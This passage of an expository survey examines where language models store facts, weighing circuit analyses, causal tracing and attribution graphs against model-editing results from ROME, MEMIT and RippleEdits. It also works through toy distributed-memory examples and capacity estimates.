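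Yao and colleagues describe an error in which GPT-2 Medium seems to have stored a fact but failed to route it to the output. The model gave the wrong answer for "The official currency of Malaysia is called". Both the correct "Ringgit" and the incorrect "Malaysian" had built up in the earlier layers, but then an attention head in layer 15 extracted "Malaysian".

Training experiments can separate the two more directly. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, trained four small models on invented biographies containing facts such as each person's university and employer. They looked for knowledge circuits at many points during training. The set of important edges changed quickly at first, then became more stable after seven passes through the data in GPT-2 Small and four in GPT-2 Medium.

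They then took the circuit's edges from four stages of GPT-2 Small's training and tested each set on versions of the model from throughout training. None of these fixed circuits improved before the turning point, not even the one with the final edges, but all of them improved after it, including the one with edges from the start of training. Since the edges in each circuit stayed the same, the improvement must have come from changes to the weights inside the components.

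The choice of edges still mattered, since circuits with edges from after the turning point ended up performing 54% better on average than those with edges from before it. But having the final edges in place was not enough while the weights were still those of an early model.

The study also raises doubts about the size of knowledge circuits. Ou and colleagues kept 20,000 edges in GPT-2 Medium to reach 70% of its performance, about 35 times as many as in the largest circuit that Yao and colleagues list for the same model. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different facts and search methods and may count edges differently. But the gap is so large that it's risky to assume either circuit shows where a piece of knowledge begins and ends in the model.

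Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe recall as a function call such as capital(Ireland), where the relation is the function, the subject is the input and the object is the output. They added noise to the subject, the relation or both in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, then restored clean vectors one at a time. The subject's vectors mattered at the subject's tokens in the early-to-middle layers, and the relation's vectors mattered at the relation's tokens in the early layers. Vectors for the object appeared later, at the final token.

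Wang and Xu tested whether these vectors have separate roles by swapping them between prompts. If the relation's vectors act as the function, replacing those for "capital" with those for "currency" should change the answer from "Dublin" to "euro" while keeping Ireland as the subject. They report that their results support this.

They also claim that the model does not encode knowledge "in a distributed manner". This goes too far, because their evidence is about which tokens carry information in the activations, while distributed storage is a claim about parameters. They added the noise at the subject and relation tokens, so restoring the early layers there unsurprisingly helped most. The information at those tokens may only specify what to look up, as the line capital(Ireland) does in an ordinary program that stores its table of capitals elsewhere.

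### Two facts in one question

Connections between components play a larger role when a question requires two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete it step by step, a model would have to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. They call Stevie Wonder the bridge entity because he links the two facts without appearing in the prompt.

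A correct answer doesn't show that the model took both steps. Yao and colleagues deleted the words for the first step from these questions, and GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA still answered some of them correctly. In effect, the models could go from a person to the currency of that person's home country when the prompt didn't mention a home country.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found better evidence of an intermediate step. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and analysed the response with an attribution graph, whose nodes are features instead of whole heads and MLP layers. Each edge estimates how much one feature contributed to another on a given prompt. A companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describes the method and applies it to an 18-layer model.

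In Claude's graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues report that they could see and manipulate the Texas step. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers later found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but had to interpret the graphs by hand in both cases.

A list of active features would not have been enough to establish this, because "Texas" and "Austin" might both be active through their separate associations with Dallas, without either leading to the other. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes this point about another Claude example, a medical diagnosis, and argues that we need to know which features activate which. It also notes that the graph reconstructs the model only approximately.

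Attribution graphs also leave out part of the route. In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the method freezes attention while it computes the graph. The graph can therefore show what a head passed on from "Dallas", but not why the head read from "Dallas".

### The best case for connections

In Yao and colleagues' graphs, the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas would be inside a node, such as an MLP layer. In an attribution graph, the same fact can appear as an edge between a Texas feature and an Austin feature. Whether a fact is in a region or a connection therefore depends partly on how large the nodes are.

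With neurons as nodes, one can work out what a connection consists of. Suppose an early neuron adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream, and a later neuron at the same position reads the stream with a vector $k$. If nothing in between changes the signal, the strength of the connection is

$$k \cdot v$$

This number depends on how well the output weights of one neuron match the input weights of the other. It isn't a parameter that training sets directly.

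Suppose the Ireland neuron writes $(2, 1)$ and the France neuron writes $(1, 2)$. Later, a Dublin neuron reads with $(1, -1)$ and a Paris neuron with $(-1, 1)$. Ireland then gives the Dublin neuron a score of $2 - 1 = 1$ and the Paris neuron a score of −1, which switches it off. France does the reverse. If a researcher swaps the output vectors of the Ireland and France neurons, the Ireland neuron still responds only to Ireland and the Dublin neuron still promotes only "Dublin", but the model now links Ireland with Paris. Swapping the input vectors of the Dublin and Paris neurons would have the same effect.

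The fact can survive even a change to every one of these weights. Rotating all four vectors by 90 degrees turns Ireland's output into $(-1, 2)$ and the Dublin neuron's input into $(1, 1)$. Their product is still 1, so the model still links Ireland with Dublin. The rotation preserves the match between the vectors. This invariance is the best reply to the objection that edges have no weights of their own, and it gives the word "represented" a definite meaning.

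It also makes the hypothesis more modest. The Ireland neuron in this example holds something about Ireland, contrary to the literal reading of Hypothesis 2, and both ends of the connection can be located. A researcher could change the fact by rewriting either end. If a real model stored the fact this way, successful edits at two different layers would be compatible with the model having only one copy of it.

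## Does a successful edit show where a fact was stored?

Much of the case that middle MLP layers store facts depends on an inference from editing. If rewriting one small set of weights makes a model name Cork as Ireland's capital, researchers infer that those weights held "Dublin", though the edit alone may not show this. The best-known example comes from ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues built to test their tracing results.

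### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes only the matrix $W_F$ in one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key is the activations of all the layer's neurons at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream there. In the 2020 account, by contrast, each neuron has its own key and value.

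To change Ireland's capital to Cork, ROME needs a key $k_*$ that stands for Ireland and a value $v_*$ that leads to "Cork". It gets $k_*$ by putting 50 short random openings before "Ireland" and averaging the neuron values at the end of the name. It then searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes "Cork" likely after "The capital of Ireland is". The search penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Ireland is a", so that the model still treats Ireland as a country. Writing $W$ for the old matrix and $\hat{W}$ for the new one, the edit is

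$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises which neurons tend to be active together, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. $\Lambda$ is a column vector that points from the layer's current output for Ireland towards the new output. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name. The new matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, and using $C$ keeps changes to the outputs for other keys as small as possible.

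In the earlier toy memory, the matrix $(4, 2)$ gave 6 for Ireland's key $(1, 1)$ and 2 for France's key $(1, -1)$. Suppose "Cork" requires an output of 10. With these two keys, $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the denominator is 1 and $\Lambda$ is $10 - 6 = 4$. The edit therefore adds $(2, 2)$, and the new matrix is $(6, 4)$. Ireland now gives 10 and France still gives 2, although both weights have changed. In a real layer, the keys for different countries overlap, so an edit for Ireland can also shift the result for France.

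Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a set of false statements such as "The Space Needle is in Paris", to test ROME. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on the edited prompt and on rewordings of it. The last column covers similar subjects whose answers should not change, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

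| Model and editing method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

These figures only compare two answers, so they don't show how probable the new one is. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on rewordings. Some edits also affected longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

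### Thousands of edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time, and its scores on GPT-J began to fall after about 32 edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a method called MEMIT that can insert thousands of facts together. For each fact, MEMIT finds the vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the subject's vector $h^L$ after layer $L$. It then divides the difference between the two over several MLP layers, with layer $l$ supplying

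$$r^{l} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, so $L$ is 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each layer contributes about the same amount. After MEMIT edited 10,000 facts, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of rewordings, and similar subjects kept their answers in 73.7% of cases. ROME scored about 50% on all three measures after the same number of edits.

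The damage to other facts accumulates over successive edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another and found that the score for similar subjects declined continuously, as it did with ROME.

MEMIT spreads its changes over six layers because small changes to many layers tend to do less harm than a large change to one, so this design is not evidence that the original fact occupied six layers. ROME can insert the same fact into a single layer, so success with either method is little evidence of how many layers held the old answer.

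### From editing to storage

The argument that ROME's success shows where facts are stored has four premises:

1. Causal tracing shows that recall depends on the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token.
2. If those layers store a fact, rewriting the association in one of them should change the answer for every wording and leave other facts alone.
3. ROME's edits largely do this, and they work best around the layers and the token where tracing found the largest effects.
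4. Edits would not work this well in weights that didn't store the fact.

Meng and colleagues give evidence for the first three. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL at many combinations of layer and token. The edits carried over to rewordings best when made at the subject's last token, with a peak at layer 18. They took this to confirm that the MLP layers identified by tracing store the facts.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which the comparison across layers supports only on average. The comparison doesn't show that a fact that tracing places in layer 20 is easier to edit there than in layer 6. If any middle MLP layer could store any fact, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, ROME could successfully insert "Cork" into a layer that had never stored "Dublin".

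### Tracing scores against edit success

Hase and colleagues took the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at each of nine layers, from the first to the last. They compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that an edit achieves. If "Cork" starts with a probability of 2% and the edit raises it to 51%, the edit has gained 49 of a possible 98 percentage points and scores 0.5. For tracing, they used the share of the lost probability that restoration recovered.

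If facts are easiest to edit where they are stored, and causal tracing finds that place, then edit success should rise with the tracing effect. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. The table gives their results for ROME, including two further scores that measure whether edits carry over to rewordings and whether they leave similar subjects unchanged.

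| Information used | Rewrite score | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% | 27.9% | 1.1% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% | 1.5% |

The first column probably slightly understates how well tracing predicts edit success. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had few failures to predict, and much of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest. The other two scores avoid this problem because the layer explains much less of their variation, but tracing still explained at most 2.4 percentage points more of it.

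The result barely changed when Hase and colleagues looked only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They tested these facts separately because most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of them, which could explain the weak link between tracing and edit success. For the 74 facts, tracing raised the explained variation in the rewrite score from 92.7% to 92.9%. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

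They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In the closest version, Fact Forcing, they added noise to the subject, as in tracing, and edited the weights until the model gave the true answer. For the Irish fact, the model had to say "Dublin" even though noise had scrambled "Ireland". Tracing was most useful here, but the gain was small. The tracing results raised the explained variation from 63.4% to 66.6% when they fine-tuned five layers, and from 42.2% to 42.5% when they used ROME. It was still better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

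Erasing facts is arguably a fairer test than replacing them, because an editor can insert a new answer anywhere but might have to edit the place where the old one is stored to remove it. Tracing added at most 0.3 points for erasure. But the edit only had to make the true answer less likely, and editing a layer could do that by suppressing the word "Dublin" even if the layer didn't hold the fact.

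These results show that edit success and tracing can't both be reliable measures of where a particular fact is stored. The results don't show which is unreliable, and both may be. Hase and colleagues argue that the two methods answer different questions. They also suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, and summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

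The choice of layer affects how well an edit works, but much the same layers work best whatever the fact. A good editing layer therefore looks more like a convenient place to intervene than the place where a particular fact is stored. Researchers often treat it that way. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, applied ROME at an editing toolkit's default layer without running causal tracing.

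Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and caution that larger models might behave differently.

### Edits at random attention heads

A component that researchers have located may look special only because they haven't tried equally good edits elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness instead of individual facts. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

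These heads seemed special at first because adding a vector that pointed from untruthful towards truthful answers improved the model's responses much more there than at random sets of 16 heads. But the researchers had calculated the vector from the same kind of data they used to choose the heads. A head with a poor probe would also get a poor vector, so the difference may have come from the quality of the vectors rather than the choice of heads.

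Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location. They trained the model to prefer truthful answers but let the training change only the chosen heads' output. At the 16 selected heads, this worked about as well as training the heads in every layer. It often worked just as well at the 16 random heads.

They then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of training the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. A researcher who tested only one of those five could have claimed that it was the single head that stores truthfulness.

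The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so the probes may have detected a real difference between heads. Truthfulness is also easier to edit than a fact, because a general shift in one direction can improve many answers at once. An edit to Ireland's capital has to change that answer without changing the answer for France, and editing random heads might not achieve that. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against inferring storage from successful edits in general than against any particular claim about where a fact is stored.

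### When the edit doesn't carry over

An edit can succeed on every rewording of a prompt and still leave related answers unchanged, as the earlier symmetry and synonym tests showed. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader test, RippleEdits, with about 5,000 edits. The table applies five of its six criteria to the Irish example.

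| Criterion | What the model should say after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Cork is the capital of Ireland, and Dublin is not. |
| Combination with a fact about the new answer | The mayor of Ireland's capital is the mayor of Cork. |
| Combination with a fact about another subject | The capital of U2's home country is Cork. |
| Other names for the subject | The capital of the Republic of Ireland is Cork. |
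| Other relations | Ireland's currency is still the euro. |

The sixth criterion applies to relations with several correct answers. For example, if an edit makes Polish an official language of Ireland, Irish and English should remain official languages.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models and found that the methods did poorly on most of the criteria, though they did better on larger models. Later papers differ on which consequences of an edit are hardest for models to handle. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst when they have to combine two facts, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest category.

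Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. The models could therefore work out at least some of the consequences of a fact given in the prompt, so poor reasoning doesn't fully explain the failures.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) focused on questions that require two to four facts. In one example, they changed the creator of the film character WALL-E to James Watt and moved the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. They then asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. They used only questions whose original facts GPT-J could recall individually. The table gives their results for GPT-J as percentages.

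| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Whole chain recalled, fact by fact | Multi-step questions answered | Answered when the model writes out its steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall every fact needed for a multi-step question 84.6% of the time, but it answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly. It did better when it wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because this broke the question into simple prompts like the ones used for editing.

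This kind of failure doesn't prove that the old fact survived the edit. A model might answer a question about the British prime minister's wife from a separate association between the office and her name, without first identifying the prime minister. An edit that changes who holds the office would leave that association in place.

The order of the steps may also matter. ROME takes its key from the end of the word "Ireland", but that word doesn't appear in "The capital of U2's home country is". The model may identify Ireland only after the edited layer, too late to retrieve the new value. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore separates questions by whether the edited fact comes first or second, and tries edits at different layers.

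### Overriding an answer and replacing a fact

Yao and colleagues traced how the new answer reached the output in edited models. In one example, they used ROME to make "Intel" the answer to a question about who created a controller. Before the edit, an attention head in layer 15 read from the word "controller" and passed on "controller". After the edit, the same head passed on "Intel", which became the top answer by that layer. ROME had written the new answer into the subject's vector at the edited layer, and the existing heads carried it to the end of the prompt.

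Fine-tuning the first MLP layer made that layer itself give "Intel" such a high score that it dominated everything that came later. With either method, the edited model also gave Intel as the creator of Windows Server. Yao and colleagues conclude that edits may not change what the model has stored and may "merely add signals into the knowledge circuits".

Their other main example shows how a strong signal can interfere. They edited the model to change the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked for the official currency of his home country. The unedited model had answered correctly, but the edited one said "China". The head that had extracted the currency now extracted "China". ROME's search for $v_*$ would encourage this kind of error because it rewards the model for producing a particular word, not for using the new fact in further steps.

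These are individual examples. They show how the new answer, "Intel", moves through the network, but not whether the old association is still in the weights.

ROME replaces what the edited layer returns for Ireland's key with $v_*$. But ROME finds $v_*$ by running the whole model, so if other layers still push towards "Dublin", the search can make the push towards "Cork" strong enough to outweigh them. The edit has replaced the fact if the edited layer held the only copy, but has overridden it if other layers also supply it. The model outputs "Cork" and gets the same score in both cases.

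One way to distinguish them is to remove the layer's contribution at "Ireland" before editing. If the model still answers "Dublin", other components can supply the fact, and an edit to that layer has to override them.

The form of ROME's update can't show where a fact was stored. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes the update as a separate matrix added to the original weights, and explains how its rank-one structure can help identify the edited layer. Subtracting that matrix would restore the original model, including its answer "Dublin", but this would be true of any change to a matrix, even one that erased the only copy of a fact.

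### Can finding a mechanism still help?

Locating mechanisms may still help with editing. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that tracing drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They also tested only a few methods of locating facts. The more precise neuron-level edits from 2025 suggest that a finer search can improve editing.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues more broadly for using located mechanisms to make editing and unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge, more robust. Robustness is a more informative test than success on the edited prompt. A different question format or a little further training might bring back "Dublin" if the edit only suppressed it, but the old answer should be harder to recover if the edit removed the association itself. An edit to the located mechanism that proved more robust than an equally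 strong edit elsewhere would be good evidence that the location matters, though the edit might still have disabled the route to the fact and left the stored fact intact.

Circuit-aware editing, as in the 2025 method CaKE, aims to improve answers to multi-step questions by making the new fact available to the components that need it at each step. Better answers would support the view that recall depends on how components work together, but they would not show that the connections store the fact. For example, an edit that placed "Cork" in both an early layer and a late one could improve multi-step answers even if "Dublin" had originally been in only one of them.

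## Could distributed storage produce the same findings?

Studies so far have found layers that matter for recall, neurons that matter for particular facts, and edits that change one fact and leave most others alone. A very small example shows that a memory in which every fact uses every neuron can produce most of these findings, so they may not mean that each fact has its own place in the network.

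### A memory with four neurons

Take an MLP layer with four neurons, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns their values into the layer's output. The layer stores two facts as a sum of outer products:

$$W = v_1 k_1^{\top} + v_2 k_2^{\top}, \qquad k_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1), \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, 1, -1)$$

The key $k_1$ is the pattern of neuron values for Ireland, and $k_2$ is the pattern for France. The vector $v_1$ adds one point to "Dublin" and $v_2$ adds one point to "Paris". Each key has length 1, and the keys are perpendicular because $k_1 \cdot k_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - 1 + 1 - 1) = 0$. The layer therefore returns exactly $v_1$ for Ireland and $v_2$ for France.

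Each neuron corresponds to one column of $W$. The first and third columns are $\tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 + v_2)$, and the second and fourth are $\tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 - v_2)$. All four columns contain both facts, so no neuron stores only the fact about Ireland.

If a researcher sets the first neuron to zero, Ireland's pattern becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(0, 1, 1, 1)$. Its dot product with $k_1$ is now 0.75 and its dot product with $k_2$ is −0.25, so the layer returns $0.75v_1 - 0.25v_2$. "Dublin" has lost a quarter of its score but still comes first. Removing other neurons gives these results:

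| Neurons removed | Output for Ireland | Output for France |
|---|---|---|
| None | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
| 1 | $0.75v_1 - 0.25v_2$ | $0.75v_2 - 0.25v_1$ |
| 2 | $0.75v_1 + 0.25v_2$ | $0.75v_2 + 0.25v_1$ |
| 1 and 3 | $0.5v_1 - 0.5v_2$ | $0.5v_2 - 0.5v_1$ |
| 2 and 4 | $0.5v_1 + 0.5v_2$ | $0.5v_1 + 0.5v_2$ |

The layer still produces both answers without any one of its neurons, or without neurons 1 and 3 together. Without both neurons 2 and 4, it no longer distinguishes Ireland from France.

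A researcher can change Ireland's capital to Cork by adding $(v_* - v_1)k_1^{\top}$ to $W$, where $v_*$ is the vector for "Cork". The layer now returns $v_*$ for Ireland. France's output changes by $(v_* - v_1)(k_1 \cdot k_2)$, which is zero. The edit changes all four columns but only one fact. ROME's update works in much the same way, with a correction for keys that overlap.

### What the example does and doesn't reproduce

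This memory reproduces the strong effect of a whole layer. Removing the layer's output loses both facts, and restoring it recovers both. The memory can also reproduce the weak effects of single layers that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. Suppose ten layers each hold $W/10$ and receive the same keys. Restoring one layer then supplies a tenth of the answer, and restoring all ten supplies all of it. An edit of the same size would work equally well in any of the ten layers, which could help explain why Hase and colleagues could learn so little from tracing scores about where to edit.

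It also produces a ranking of "important" neurons. Without neuron 1, the gap between "Dublin" and "Paris" is still one point, but it falls to half a point without neuron 2. A method that measures this gap would select neurons 2 and 4 for both Ireland and France.

With a less even key, some neurons stand out even more. If Ireland's key were $(0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, the four neurons would supply 64%, 16%, 16% and 4% of the score for "Dublin". An attribution method with a strict cut-off might report only the first, even though the other three supply more than a third of the score. The knowledge neurons in BERT could likewise be the strongest contributors in a larger group, since most of the right answer's probability remained without them.

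The example doesn't reproduce the finding that suppressing one neuron can remove the facts about one entity. To suppress Barack Obama's entity cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3. The same change to neuron 1 here would give $-v_2$ for Ireland and $-v_1$ for France, so the layer would lose both facts. If the keys were spread evenly over 10,000 neurons, the change would reduce each fact's score by only 0.04%. Suppressing one neuron in an evenly distributed memory can therefore remove all the facts or almost nothing, but it can't remove the facts about Obama while keeping those about Trump.

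Entity cells don't rule out distributed storage, though, because they may help retrieve facts without storing them. If an earlier Ireland neuron supplied the key $k_1$ to this layer, suppressing that neuron would remove the fact about Ireland without affecting the one about France. Entity cells are therefore better evidence against distributed recognition of names than against distributed storage of facts.

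### More facts than neurons

Four neurons have room for only four perpendicular keys. To see what happens with five facts, add the keys $\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, -1, 1)$, and then a fifth key, $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, which has a dot product of 0.5 with each of the others. The layer's output for the fifth fact is

$$W k_5 = v_5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4)$$

The right answer gets one point and four wrong answers get half a point each. For Ireland, the output is now $v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_5$, so "Dublin" still has the highest score. The layer holds five facts in four neurons, with some interference.

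This is a simple case of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They found that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference between features, but this does little harm if few of them are active at once.

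Setting neuron 1 to zero in the five-fact memory erases the fifth key, so the layer loses the fifth fact but still answers the other four correctly, even though neuron 1 helps store all five. Because a memory can be uneven in this way, a neuron may help store other facts even when removing it changes only one answer.

### An attempt to decode one set of facts

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how a real model stores facts in superposition. They expected facts to suit this kind of storage because a model never has to recall the sports of Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth at the same token, so the two facts seldom interfere.

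A Google DeepMind team studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes, each of whom played baseball, basketball or American football. Two early attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers then turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. The team found that these five layers were enough to give the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes with two-token names.

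A surname alone isn't enough to identify an athlete, so some part of the network has to respond to the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan". The researchers first tested whether single neurons do this in one step and supply everything the model knows about the person. If so, the five layers should work independently. But performance fell considerably when the researchers replaced what one layer passed to another with its average, especially when the connection came from the first of the five layers.

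If the model had an entity cell for each person, the same neurons should also have mattered for every fact about that person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall and removed each neuron in the five layers in turn. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the years of his NBA draft and of an Olympic Games. This is evidence against an entity cell for Jordan, though it covers only one athlete in one model.

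Another test measured how much of the work of combining the names each neuron did. For a given neuron, let $E$ be its average value for a type of name. The researchers calculated

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other surname}) - E(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + E(\text{neither})$$

A neuron that responds only to the full name, with a value of 1, scores $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. A neuron that adds one point for each name scores $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$, because it has no extra response to the combination. For the neurons with the most direct influence on the sport, a median of about 23% of this effect came from the neuron's own non-linear step, so most of the combining had happened earlier. The researchers acknowledge that this test involved many subjective choices.

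They then considered a two-stage process, in which the first layers give each name a distinctive code and later layers use the code to look up the sport. If the first stage contained no information about sport, a probe on those layers should have predicted the sport no better than chance. Instead, probes improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A mixture of the two stages could still be right, but the team found this very hard to disprove.

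They did find one neuron with a clear role. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89.3% of the time, and replacing its value with its average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". And because it responds to hundreds of players, it doesn't give any one player's sport a separate location.

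Nanda and colleagues stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, and they describe their attempt to explain the layers neuron by neuron as largely a failure. They argue that there may be little to explain, because George Brett's sport can't be inferred from Tim Duncan's, and training doesn't favour an orderly arrangement of unrelated facts. They recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying what later layers do with its output.

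The failure doesn't prove that storage is distributed, since the researchers' methods could have missed a compact arrangement. They also note that 1,500 facts were few compared with about 50,000 neurons. The better evidence is that several of the specific neuron-level predictions they tested were wrong.

### How many parameters does a fact need?

There is also a theoretical argument against giving each fact its own neuron. If any of 200 cities could be a country's capital, specifying the right one takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024, from controlled experiments with synthetic facts, that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, storing one capital takes the capacity of about four parameters.

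A neuron has far more than four parameters. In Pythia-2.8B, the vectors in the residual stream have 2,560 entries, so each neuron has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights. Reserving one neuron for a capital would take more than a thousand times the capacity that the fact needs. A neuron that served many facts about Ireland would waste less, and some waste might do no harm in a model with spare capacity. But the estimate of two bits per parameter is an average over the whole model, so it doesn't mean that any particular four parameters contain "Dublin".

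*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate weights that store a chosen set of facts without training. The design turns each subject into a short code for its answer, then expands the code into a full vector. It needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction, and its size grows with the number of facts at about the same rate as a trained MLP's.

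The number of parameters needed to store one fact also depends on the other facts. Dugan and colleagues developed a measure of how easily a set of answer vectors can be told apart, and it accounted for more than 97% of the variation in how large an MLP had to be. If the vectors for "Dublin" and "Cork" are nearly the same, storing either answer reliably takes more parameters.

*MLPs are Hebbians* gives a related construction and calculates how many facts it can hold. The right answer gets a signal from its own fact and interference from all the others. If the keys and values point in evenly spread directions, the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one is at least

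$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

Here $F$ is the number of facts, $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ is the length of the input and output vectors, and $C$ is a constant. Since $md$ is in the denominator, the number of facts a layer can hold grows roughly with its number of weights. A layer can therefore hold many more facts than it has neurons, but only if the facts share neurons.

*MLPs are Hebbians* also proves that any MLP is mathematically equivalent to a memory of this general type, once its neuron values are rescaled and recombined. Like the key-value formula, this holds even for an untrained MLP, so the capacity results are more informative. Trained models seem to use their parameters about as efficiently as theory allows, up to a constant factor, whereas schemes with one neuron per fact scale less well. This is a good reason to doubt that models generally dedicate a neuron to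 each fact, though some popular entities could still have their own neurons.

Both constructions also allow facts to be edited by replacing the whole layer. In small single-layer transformers, Dugan and colleagues replaced the entire MLP with one that stored different facts. The transformer then gave the new answers accurately, and its prediction error on other tokens rose by only about 3%. The facts in such a model share weights within a layer that can be replaced as a unit, so their storage is both distributed and modular.

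### Facts in the subject's own vector

The constructions above store facts in the MLP. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* shows that a network can instead store them in the vector that represents the subject. Ireland's vector would contain codes for Dublin, the euro and other facts about the country, and the MLP would pick out the code needed to answer the question.

In the theoretical construction, each code has its own block of numbers in the subject's vector. The fact about Ireland's capital therefore has its own parameters, in the block for capitals in Ireland's row of the table of token vectors. In small trained networks, the codes were instead added together, so Ireland's codes share the same numbers, but those numbers are still separate from France's.

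To test whether the trained MLP stored the facts in its own weights, the study froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded different facts. The MLP retrieved the new facts without further training, though it should have failed if its weights had stored the old ones.

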